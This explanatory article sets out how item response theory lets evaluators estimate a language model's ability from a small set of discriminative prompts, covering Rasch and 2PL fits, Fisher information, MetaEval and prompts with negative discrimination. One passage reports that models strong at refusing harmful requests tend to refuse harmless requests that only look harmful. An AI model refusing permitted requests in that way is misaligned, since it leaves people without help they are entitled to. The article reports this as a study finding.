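# Estimating a Language Model's Ability from a Small Set of Discriminative Prompts

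## How can a few prompts tell us how able a model is?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, such as exam questions, programming tasks or requests that a safe model should refuse, and a rule for marking each answer. Evaluators run a model on all N prompts, mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and report the pass rate, the number of passes divided by N. Developers repeat the full run for each new model and each checkpoint, an intermediate version saved during training.

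Earlier models have often already answered every prompt in the collection. Researchers can use those answers to estimate how hard each prompt is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, and then test a new model on only a small, well-chosen set. The statistical methods come from educational testing, where examiners have long had to judge candidates from a limited number of questions.

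### The price of a full run

Costs have risen most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by reading files, running commands and calling tools. Each step calls the model at least once, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) reports prices for such runs, collected from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, cost $715 to $935, depending on which of three frontier models was used. A pass over the 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal cost up to $2,270. A team tuning an agent pays for another pass after every change to its instructions or tools. At the lowest of these prices, thirty passes cost about $21,000. Running fifty typical tasks instead of all 500 would cost roughly $70 a pass.

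Comparing many models also raises the cost of evaluation. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public comparison of AI agents, took 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks are much cheaper per prompt, but repeated runs still add up. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives the example of Pythia, a family of 16 open models whose developers published 154 checkpoints of each. Evaluating every checkpoint on a single benchmark to follow the models' progress would take 2,464 full runs.

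Much of this money goes to prompts that give very little information. Nearly every model passes the easy prompts in a typical benchmark and fails the hardest ones. A prompt that all models pass adds the same amount to every pass rate and leaves the models' order unchanged. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and dropped 188 of the 5,255 prompts before analysis because they had no usable answers or drew the same result from every model. Prompts also overlap, since two that require the same skill tend to sort the models in the same way. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from three widely used benchmarks that fewer than 20% of the prompts can give results close to those of the full set.

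### The response matrix

Suppose 100 models have each answered the same 1,000 prompts, the example that opens the textbook *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025). The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, where 1 is a pass and 0 is a fail. This table is the response matrix, and the models in its rows are the existing models. The mean of a row is that model's pass rate, and the mean of a column is the share of models that passed that prompt. If the benchmark behaves well, sorting the rows from strong to weak and the columns from easy to hard gathers the ones in one corner and the zeros in the opposite corner, with a ragged diagonal border between them.

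Large tables of this kind already exist. Truong and Koyejo use one from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, that has 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. Tables for agents are smaller. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses one from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with 101 agents and 89 tasks. Each agent tried each task five times, so the cells hold fractions instead of ones and zeros. Somebody has to pay for these full runs, as Ling and colleagues point out, so the method saves money only when the results are public or the same benchmark will be used for many later models.

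A new model adds an empty row to the table. The evaluator fills in a few of its cells by running the model on a reduced set of prompts, then applies a recovery rule, a formula that estimates the full run's results from those few answers. This works to the extent that rows follow a pattern. If strong models pass nearly everything that weak models pass and others too, a handful of cells near the border between passes and failures is enough to place a new row in the sorted table.

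Psychologists worked out the statistics of such tables long before language models existed. Truong and Koyejo trace this work to L. L. Thurstone, who showed in 1927 how to place attitudes and preferences on a numerical scale by having people compare things in pairs. In 1960 Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published a model for intelligence and attainment tests. It belongs to a family of models called item response theory (IRT), in which an "item" is a prompt, and IRT now supports adaptive exams such as the GRE. Language researchers began using IRT around 2016, when Lalor and colleagues estimated the performance of AI systems with it. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) applied it to programs that play Atari games, and Rodriguez and colleagues applied it to a reading comprehension leaderboard in 2021. In 2024 tinyBenchmarks reduced MMLU,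 a general-knowledge test of some 14,000 questions, to 100 questions. *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI evaluation as a whole should move from long fixed tests to adaptive tests of the kind people take.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

A latent-trait model, the general name for models of this family, assumes that each language model has an ability that nobody can observe directly, and that this ability and the properties of a prompt together fix the chance of a pass. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

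P = σ(θ − b)

Here P is the probability that a given model passes a given prompt, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the prompt's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, P is σ(0) = 0.5, so a prompt's difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing it.

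A model with ability 1 passes a prompt of difficulty 0 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.37, or 0.73. The probability is 0.5 on a prompt of difficulty 1 and 1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 1 / 3.72, or 0.27, on a prompt of difficulty 2.

The Rasch model treats every prompt as equally good at telling models apart. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, drops that assumption:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The new symbol a, a positive number, is the prompt's discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. On a prompt of difficulty 0 with a = 3, a model of ability 0.5 passes with probability σ(1.5) = 0.82 and a model of ability −0.5 passes with probability 0.18. With a = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.56 and 0.44, so a single answer is hardly better than a coin toss for deciding which model is stronger.

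Evaluators often run language models at temperature zero, a setting that makes them give much the same answer each time. Truong and Koyejo stress this difference from human candidates. A probability of 0.73 is then best read as a proportion of prompts, meaning that a model of ability 1 should pass about 73% of the prompts with difficulty 0.

On a multiple-choice test, a model with no relevant ability still gets some answers right by chance. The three-parameter model accounts for this with a floor c, so that P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)), where c might be about 0.25 for a question with four options. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits the Rasch, 2PL and three-parameter models to 53 response matrices. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the 2PL was the right compromise on their safety benchmarks. The discriminations they estimated varied about tenfold within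 every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight. Adding the guessing floor improved a standard measure of fit, one that penalises extra parameters, on only one benchmark.

The Rasch model and the 2PL both give a language model with higher ability a higher predicted chance of success on every prompt, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out for the 2PL. This does not fit a language model that is excellent at law and poor at algebra if the benchmark mixes the two. Both formulas also assume that, for a given ability, passing one prompt does not change the odds of passing another, which fails when several questions share one passage of text. Prediction error, the gap between the predicted probability and the actual result, shows where a prompt departs from these assumptions,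 and researchers can use it to score prompts.

### Fitting the prompts, then placing a new model

At the start nobody knows the abilities, the difficulties or the discriminations, and the response matrix has to supply them all. The difficulty is circular: a hard prompt is one that only able models pass, and an able model is one that passes hard prompts. If the abilities were known, finding a and b for one prompt would be an ordinary curve-fitting problem on one column. If the prompt parameters were known, finding θ for one model would be a similar problem on one row. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe the classical way out, Birnbaum's method, which alternates between the two:

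1. Give every existing model a starting ability, for instance its number of passes.
2. Hold the abilities fixed, and for each prompt find the a and b that make its column of passes and fails most probable.
3. Hold those values fixed, and for each model find the θ that makes its row most probable.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the fit is good enough or after a set number of rounds.

Later methods often replace the individual abilities in step 2 with a bell curve and average over it. This is called marginal maximum likelihood, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fit their prompts this way.

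*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, and neither does doubling them all while halving every discrimination. Analysts therefore set the scale by convention, usually by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Zhuang and colleagues interpret an ability of 1.6 on this scale as 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models in the analysis. A different choice of existing models would shift the number.

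This kind of fitting is also harder with language models because there are fewer of them to test. Human tests typically have thousands of candidates and a modest number of questions, whereas a benchmark may have thousands of prompts and a few dozen models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had 24 models, so it had to estimate two numbers for each prompt from 24 passes and fails. If every model above some ability passes a prompt and every model below it fails, the prompt looks ideal, but the fit keeps improving as *a* grows, so the estimate of *a* grows without limit. The usual remedy is a prior, a mild assumption about which values are plausible, which pulls extreme estimates back.

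Estimating a new model's ability is much easier, because the prompt parameters have already been estimated from the existing models' results and stay fixed. Suppose a reduced set has three prompts of difficulty −1, 0 and 1, all with discrimination 1, and the new model passes two of them. The best-fitting ability is the θ at which the three pass probabilities add up to 2. This is θ = 0.8, where the probabilities are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. If the model had passed all three, there would be no finite estimate, because a higher θ would always fit better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid this by assuming beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve around 0.

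The calculation did not depend on which two prompts the model passed, because under the Rasch model the number of passes contains all the information the answers give about ability. Under the 2PL, each pass counts in proportion to its prompt's discrimination. If the three discriminations were 2, 1 and 0.5, a model that passed the first two prompts would have a weighted total of 3, and would get a higher ability estimate than a model that passed the last two, whose total would be 1.5. Truong and Koyejo point out that the plain pass rate on an ordinary leaderboard is therefore a complete summary of ability only if the Rasch model holds. They also describe a long dispute over what to do when it does not. Rasch's followers would drop the prompts that do not fit, and the other school would keep them and model their differences.

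### Where a prompt is most informative

Three answers give a very rough estimate, and some prompts would have narrowed it more than others. Fisher information measures how much an answer to a prompt narrows the estimate of ability, for a model at a given ability level. For a pass-or-fail answer it is the square of the slope of P, as ability changes, divided by the variance of the answer, P(1 − P). Under the 2PL the slope is aP(1 − P), and the division leaves

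I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Under the Rasch model, a is 1 and the information simplifies to P(1 − P). This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when P is 0.5, which happens when the language model's ability equals the prompt's difficulty. It falls towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1.

| Ability minus difficulty | P, a = 1 | Information, a = 1 | P, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
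| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.998 | 0.01 |

If answers are independent, the information from several prompts adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. For the three prompts above, the total at θ = 0.8 is 0.58 and the standard error is 1.3, which is wider than the typical spread among the existing models. Twenty-five prompts of discrimination 1, all with difficulty equal to the model's ability, would reduce the standard error to 0.4. If those prompts were all three units too easy or too hard, it would take about 138 of them to reach 0.4. Doubling a prompt's discrimination quadruples its peak information, so 25 matched prompts with a = 2 give as much information as 100 with a = 1.

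The table also shows that, two units away from its difficulty, the sharper prompt is less informative than the blunt one, because its curve has already flattened out. A set made only of sharp prompts with the same difficulty would place models near that level very precisely but reveal little about how far the others are above or below it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore build their fixed tests from prompts with high information across the whole range of abilities. The alternative is adaptive testing, in which a computer picks the next prompt to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. Either way, the information is an estimate computed from fitted values of a and b, so errors in those values carry over.

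### Score, ranking and ability

Someone using a reduced set of prompts may want to estimate a model's full-benchmark score, the ranking of several models, or the ability itself, and a set that estimates one of these well may estimate another poorly. Suppose three models would score 82%, 78% and 77% on the full benchmark. A reduced set that gave them 90%, 70% and 50% would rank them correctly but miss the last score by 27 points. Another that gave them 82%, 77% and 78% would be within a point on every score but swap the last two models. Ling and colleagues similarly warn that a subset that preserves an overall ranking can still distort the gaps between scores or reverse models that are close together. Researchers therefore evaluate scores and rankings separately, typically using the average size of the error for scores and a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, for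 rankings.

Ability differs more from the pass rate, because it accounts for how hard the prompts were. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores 70% on hard prompts and should be assigned a higher ability than one that scores 90% on easy ones. Under the Rasch formula, a 70% pass rate on prompts that all have difficulty 2 implies an ability of about 2.8, while a 90% pass rate on prompts that all have difficulty −2 implies only about 0.2. Ability is therefore the natural quantity for comparing models that answered different prompts. Someone reproducing a published leaderboard needs the score, however, and must convert the estimated ability back into a pass rate over all N prompts, including those the new model never saw.

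## What makes a prompt discriminative?

A prompt is discriminative when stronger models pass it more often than weaker ones. This differs from difficulty, which in its simplest form is the share of models that fail the prompt, regardless of which ones.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *IDGen*, illustrate the difference between difficulty and discrimination with two models that can each score from 0 to 3 on a prompt. If both score 0, the prompt has the highest possible difficulty but zero discrimination, because it doesn't separate the models. If one scores 0 and the other 3, the difficulty falls to 1.5 and the discrimination rises to its maximum of 1. Their discrimination index is the average score of the better half of the models minus that of the worse half, divided by the top mark. Because the index sorts models by their scores on the prompt itself, it can never be negative, and a prompt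 that only weak models pass can do well on it. A useful measure also has to account for whether the models that pass do well on other prompts.

Difficulty and discrimination are easy to confuse. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of students' answers, includes a test in which language models judge which of two problems better separates able students from struggling ones. The best model was right 46.9% of the time, worse than chance, perhaps because the models treated harder problems as more discriminating. Researchers therefore compute discrimination from actual answers.

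### Correlation with the rest of the score

The corrected point-biserial correlation needs only the response matrix. It compares a prompt's column of passes and fails with each model's rest score, which is its number of passes on all the other prompts:

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average rest score of the models that passed the prompt, M₀ is the average for those that failed, s is the standard deviation of all the rest scores, and p is the share of models that passed. The result is an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1. It is called "corrected" because the rest score leaves out the prompt, so the prompt isn't partly correlated with itself.

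Suppose we run five models on a benchmark of 103 prompts. The table shows three of the prompts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, uses each model's score on the other 100 as the rest score for all three.

| Model | Passes on the other 100 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

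The rest scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 28.3. The models that passed prompt 1 average 70 on the rest, and the two that failed average 20. The pass rate is 0.6, so r = (70 − 20) / 28.3 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.87.

Every model passed prompt 2, so M₀ is undefined and the formula gives no value. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) removed 1,685 of 20,986 questions because every generative model in their pool gave the same answer.

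Prompt 3 has the same pass rate as prompt 1, but the models that passed it average 43.3 on the other prompts and those that failed it average 60. This gives r = (43.3 − 60) / 28.3 × 0.49 = −0.29. With only five models, a value that small could easily be due to chance.

Test designers often treat a correlation of at least 0.30 as good and one below 0.10 as poor. *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, applies these thresholds to 831 of its questions, but uses the total score instead of the rest score. It counts 684 as good and 59 as poor, and its true/false questions have the lowest average correlation, about 0.25. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses the rest score on MMLU and finds one question with a correlation of 0.84 and others near or below zero.

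The correlation favours prompts of medium difficulty. If only model A passed a prompt, the passing model would outrank every failing one, but r would be (90 − 40) / 28.3 × 0.4 = 0.71, lower than for prompt 1. Yet only this kind of prompt separates the best model from the second best. The measure also assumes that the rest score reflects one ability. On a benchmark that mixes several, a good algebra question may correlate weakly with a total that comes mostly from law and history questions.

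*Learning More from Less* (2026) uses a cruder alternative, the pass rate among the top 27% of models by overall score minus the pass rate among the bottom 27%. With five models, this compares only A and E, and gives 1 for prompt 1 and 0 for prompt 3. It is easy to explain but ignores the results of models in the middle of the ranking.

### The 2PL discrimination parameter

In the 2PL formula, P = σ(a(θ − b)), the discrimination a (the steepness of the curve) and the difficulty b are separate parameters, so a prompt that only the best models pass can be as discriminative as one that half the models pass. Prompts vary widely in discrimination. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2PL to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On three of them, most prompts had low discrimination and a few had very high discrimination.

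A high value of a can mislead because estimates from a small pool are unstable and because the value does not indicate where on the ability scale the prompt is useful. A prompt may separate very weak models from all the others almost perfectly and still be useless for comparing two good ones.

A low discrimination value may mean that the answers are mostly noise, or that the prompt depends on a skill other than the one the rest of the benchmark measures. The 2PL represents both cases the same way, with a flatter curve. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* distinguishes them by placing language models and prompts as points in a shared space, where the distance between a model and a prompt also affects the chance of a pass.

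### Total Fisher information

Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows the estimate of ability at a given level, takes both steepness and location into account. To turn it into a single score for a prompt, an evaluator computes it at the ability of each existing model and adds up the results:

T = Σₘ a²Pₘ(1 − Pₘ)

Pₘ is the probability that existing model m passes the prompt. The totals for five models with abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are as follows.

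| Discrimination a | Difficulty b | Total information T |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.85 |

The three prompts with a = 2 are equally steep, but the one at difficulty 4 is too hard for all five models and provides about a tenth as much information as the less steep prompt in the middle. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows the same pattern on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, where higher discrimination added little when a prompt's difficulty was far from the model's ability.

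T's weakness is that it scores each prompt on its own. If most existing models have similar abilities, the prompts with the highest totals will cluster at that level, and a set made of them will measure the same narrow range repeatedly. This may explain a poor result from Spagliardi and colleagues, who used the prompts with the highest totals to rank ten held-out models and compared that ranking with the one from the full benchmark. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, the 51 prompts with the highest totals, out of 1,000, gave a rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for random prompts. Of the 77 models in that data, 67 scored above 95%.

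Spagliardi and colleagues also built a set one prompt at a time, each time adding the prompt that most reduced the sum of the standard errors of the existing models' ability estimates. This raised the correlation to 0.87, probably because it avoids adding a second prompt at a level the set already covers, which would reduce the errors very little. On AIR-Bench 2024, a much larger benchmark, the simple total did as well as adaptive testing, with a correlation of 0.94 from 38 prompts.

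Errors in a and b also cause errors in T. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) averages the information over many plausible parameter values instead of using only the single best estimate. Averaging gave better rankings in eight of ten tests, but neither method reliably beat random prompts at recovering the full-benchmark ranking.

### MetaEval: known and unknown answers

All the measures above reduce an answer to a pass or a fail. In multiple-choice tests, the choice of wrong option may also provide information about the model. *MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) bases a measure of discrimination on this idea, using signal detection theory, which describes how an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. The correct option is the signal and the wrong options are the noise.

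Each option k has a fixed appeal bₖ. Every time a model answers, random noise is added to each appeal and the model picks the option with the highest total. The model can be in one of two states for each prompt. In the "unknown" state only the appeals and the noise matter. In the "known" state the correct option gets a bonus, d, and this bonus is the prompt's discrimination. For a particular shape of noise, the chance of a correct answer in the two states has a simple form:

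P(correct | unknown) = exp(b*) / (exp(b*) + W)

P(correct | known) = exp(b* + d) / (exp(b* + d) + W)

Here b* is the appeal of the correct option and W is the sum of exp(bₖ) over the wrong ones. Suppose a question has four equally appealing options. A model that does not know the answer has a 25% success rate. If d = 2, a model that knows the answer has a success rate of 7.39 / (7.39 + 3) = 71%, which is 46 percentage points higher. If d = 0, the two rates are equal. If d = −1, the "known" state lowers the success rate to 11%.

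The chance that a model is in the known state is σ(α·θ), where θ is now a list of abilities and α is a list of weights for how much the prompt draws on each. Wang and colleagues tried between one and ten abilities. They fitted all the parameters together, choosing the values that made the models' actual choices most probable. They used data from 213 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 80% for fitting and 20% for testing.

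A negative d is evidence of a bad prompt only if the fitting procedure fixes which state is which. Otherwise, reversing the signs of d and α and adding the old d to b* swaps the names of the two states without changing any probability.

The five benchmarks were:

- ARC-Challenge, with 1,172 science questions
- MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions that have up to ten options each
- BIG-Bench Hard, with about 5,700 reasoning tasks
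- the extended version of GPQA, with 546 graduate-level science questions
- MuSR, with 756 multi-step reasoning problems

Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's prompts into five groups by d. The group with the highest values ranked the models much as the full benchmark did, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. The ranking from the group with the lowest values correlated negatively with the full ranking, which suggests that the sign of d carries information in practice. MuSR, GPQA and MMLU-Pro had many prompts with negative d.

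They then built the reduced sets by clustering prompts with similar d, appeals and weights α, and taking one prompt from each cluster rather than simply choosing the prompts with the highest d. The sets had up to 125 prompts for the three smaller benchmarks and up to 300 for the other two. At the largest sizes, the plain pass rate on the set differed from the score on the full benchmark by 2.7 points on average. Combining it with the fitted model's predictions for the unseen prompts reduced the error to 2.3 points. The error was lowest on MMLU-Pro, averaging 1.2 points with 300 prompts, or 2.5% of the benchmark.

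Wang and colleagues compared MetaEval with sets built by clustering prompts according to which models passed and failed them. MetaEval had lower errors nearly everywhere, but on GPQA with 125 prompts the simpler clustering method had an error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 for MetaEval. They did not test random sets. By a rough calculation, for a model that passes half of the prompts, a random set of 300 from MMLU-Pro would miss by about 2.3 points on average, and a random set of 125 from GPQA by about 3.1. MetaEval's MMLU-Pro result is therefore a real improvement on random selection, but its GPQA result is hardly better.

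In another test they estimated abilities from prompts with high d and, separately, from prompts with d near zero. The high-d estimates predicted answers to the remaining prompts with errors 4.8 to 7.9 points lower across the five benchmarks. Using more than the 25 most discriminative prompts helped little. Weighting every prompt by its d also changed the top ten on all the benchmarks, and two models on MuSR moved five places.

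*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a related statistical model to the answers of 189 language models on 31,554 questions. Knowing which wrong option a language model chose roughly doubled the Fisher information per question. This gain is limited to multiple-choice prompts, and many agent tasks are graded only as pass or fail.

### When weaker models do better

Discrimination is negative when weaker models pass a prompt more often than stronger ones. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proves that this cannot happen under the Rasch model, except by chance. If the probability of passing rises with ability on every prompt, success on one prompt must correlate positively with success on the others. A clearly negative correlation therefore shows that something other than the shared ability decides which models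 pass.

The most commonly suspected cause of a negative correlation is a wrong answer key. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is C but the key lists B. Strong models choose C and fail, while weak models guess and pass about a quarter of the time. If only models C, D and E in the table above had passed a prompt, its correlation would be −0.87.

Faulty grading has the same effect. Truong and colleagues found a question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In a safety benchmark, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and the models that misunderstood it and wrote about an actual bird scored higher. The researchers used each question's average correlation with the others to flag the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. Human reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions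 in a benchmark.

Land and Bikel looked for wrong keys directly. For each question, they fitted one curve in which the strongest models almost always agree with the key and another in which they almost never do, and checked which fitted better. They used 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions that most favoured the second curve, 95% had a wrong key, according to a strong language model that had reviewed several other models' answers. Selecting questions by their low correlation with the rest of the score did nearly as well, at 88%, while selecting them by a low value of a in the 2PL did worse, at 72.5%. Analysts usually restrict a to positive numbers, so a reversed prompt gets a value near zero and can't be distinguished from a noisy one.

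Land and Bikel traced the errors to automatic labelling rules, mistakes copied from older benchmarks, and questions with no single best answer. Such errors can greatly affect scores. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, reports that models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the faulty questions after correction.

Some prompts with negative discrimination are sound. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models with high ability on two benchmarks of harmful requests, which models should refuse, tended to have low ability on a benchmark of harmless requests that only look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). If someone merged all three into one safety score, a helpful answer would be correct on nearly two thirds of the prompts, and the prompts where refusing is correct would probably have negative discrimination. Without those prompts, the score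 would not penalize models that comply with every request, so it is safer to read prompts with negative discrimination before deleting them.

### Discrimination depends on the pool of models

Every measure here depends on both the prompt and the models that answered it. In the five-model table, prompt 1 is excellent and prompt 3 looks broken. Without the two weakest models, D and E, every remaining model passes prompt 1, so it has no discrimination. Among the same three models, A, which has a rest score of 90, passes prompt 3, while B and C, whose rest scores average 60, fail it. The correlation for prompt 3 therefore rises from −0.29 to 0.87.

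In *Lost in Benchmarks*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in real data. They deliberately included four weak models among the 12 language models they tested, fitted a latent-trait model to the answers on 41,871 prompts, and picked the 400 prompts with the highest discrimination. With the weak models included, these prompts spread the scores much more widely than the full collection did. Without the weak models, the variance of the scores was zero to four decimal places. The selected prompts separated the weak models from the strong ones but did not separate the strong ones from one another.

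The 400 prompts with the highest Fisher information still separated the strong models. Their ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.24 for the full collection. At most eight models remained, so swapping a single pair would change the correlation by 0.07 or more.

Discrimination is easier to estimate with models of widely varying ability, since a curve can only show a steep rise if there are models on both sides of it. Ramachandran, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks*, studied 91 image classifiers and included half-trained versions because strong models alone give a poorer fit. The most discriminative images had difficulties close to the abilities of the models in the pool. Ranking the 91 models on just the ten most discriminative images gave a Kendall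 correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the whole validation set. With a pool of much better or much worse classifiers, other images would probably have been the most discriminative.

Modest changes to the pool of models matter less. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* tested this on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions by repeatedly drawing 72 models at random from a pool of 122 and recomputing each question's correlation with the rest of the score. Over 1,000 draws, the new values had an average correlation of 0.97 with those from the original 72 models. Because all the draws came from the same broad population, this shows that the estimates are stable when similar models replace one another, but not whether they are stable when the whole pool becomes stronger.

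## How does prediction error score a prompt?

Prediction error measures how much the answers to a prompt differ from the predictions of a fitted latent-trait model, which estimates each existing language model's chance of passing the prompt. Large errors have two possible causes. The answers may depend on something besides ability and difficulty, or the chance of passing may have been close to 50%, which makes the outcome hard to predict. These causes call for opposite decisions about the prompt, so most of the work in using this score is determining which one is responsible.

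### Computing the error

The calculation needs only the response matrix and a fitted latent-trait model:

1. Fit the latent-trait model, for instance the Rasch model, to the existing models' answers.
2. Compute the predicted pass probability P for each existing model on the prompt.
3. Subtract P from the actual answer x, which is 1 or 0, and square the gap.
4. Average the squared gaps over the M existing models.

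error = (1/M) Σₘ (xₘ − Pₘ)²

Perfect predictions give an error of 0. Predicting 0.5 for every answer gives an error of 0.25 on every prompt, so a latent-trait model with an error above 0.25 on a prompt does worse there than always guessing 0.5. In a conference talk, *Stop Evaluating Models Like It's the 50s*, Vidal (2026) describes a question that Gemini 3 Pro failed even though the fitted curve gave it an 86% chance of passing. The gap is −0.86, and its square is 0.74.

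Suppose five existing models have abilities −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Only the three strongest pass prompt A, all five pass prompt B, and only the models with abilities −2, 0 and 2 pass prompt C. A and C have the same pass rate, so the Rasch model gives them the same difficulty, about −0.5. No finite difficulty fits B best, because a lower difficulty always fits slightly better, so suppose a prior stops the fit at −4.

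| Ability | P, prompts A and C | Answer, A | Squared gap, A | Answer, C | Squared gap, C | P, prompt B | Squared gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.014 |
| −1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
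| Average | | | 0.07 | | 0.33 | | 0.003 |

Nearly all of C's error comes from two answers, the pass by the weakest model and the failure by the second strongest.

A common variant replaces the squared gap with log-loss, which is −ln P for a pass and −ln(1 − P) for a fail. On the same answers, A gets 0.29, B gets 0.04 and C gets 0.89, while predicting 0.5 throughout would give 0.69. Both scores rank the prompts in the same order here, but log-loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If a model with a 99% chance of passing fails, the squared gap is 0.98 and the log-loss is 4.6. At 99.9%, the squared gap barely changes, but the log-loss rises to 6.9. One careless failure by a very strong model can therefore dominate a prompt's log-loss, which is a reason to prefer the squared gap when the pool of models is small.

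### Why the answers must be held out

The errors in the table are too low because the same answers are used to fit the difficulty and test the predictions. We can measure how much too low by leaving out one model at a time, refitting the difficulty on the other four, and predicting the missing answer. When the model with ability 0 is left out, prompt A's difficulty moves to 0 and the prediction for that model becomes 0.5, so its squared gap rises from 0.14 to 0.25. Across all five models, A's error rises from 0.07 to 0.14 and C's from 0.33 to 0.47.

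More flexible latent-trait models make the problem worse. The 2PL could bring A's error arbitrarily close to zero by making the curve steeper. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reports log-loss per answer for each of its 53 response matrices, measured on the same answers used for fitting. The 2PL had lower log-loss than the Rasch model on all 53. This was certain in advance, because the Rasch model is a 2PL with all discriminations equal, and the extra freedom can only improve the fit to those answers.

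A structure of ability that fits the existing answers better can predict held-out answers worse. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using results from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The most flexible structure had the best in-sample fit, scoring 0.04 on a standard index where lower is better, against 0.06 for a single general ability. On held-out answers, the chance that a randomly chosen pass had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen fail was 0.90 for the single ability and 0.77 for the most flexible structure. The average gap between prediction and answer was also smaller for the single ability, at 0.23 against 0.32.

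An evaluator can hold out answers in two ways. Hiding random cells of the response matrix tests whether the latent-trait model can fill gaps for language models already in the fit. Hiding whole rows, each with one language model's answers, is closer to the real task, because a new model's answers aren't used in the fit. The evaluator estimates the hidden model's ability from its answers to the other prompts, then predicts its answer to the prompt under test. Splitting the existing models into five groups, for example, and hiding each group in turn gives a held-out prediction for every cell. Holding out answers changes the scores only slightly with hundreds of models and one fitted number per prompt, but with 24 models and two fitted numbers it can change which prompts look good.

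### Chance and misfit

Suppose that a model's true chance of passing a prompt is q and the latent-trait model predicts p. The answer is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q, so the expected squared gap is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2qp + p²

Adding and subtracting q² turns this into

expected squared gap = q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

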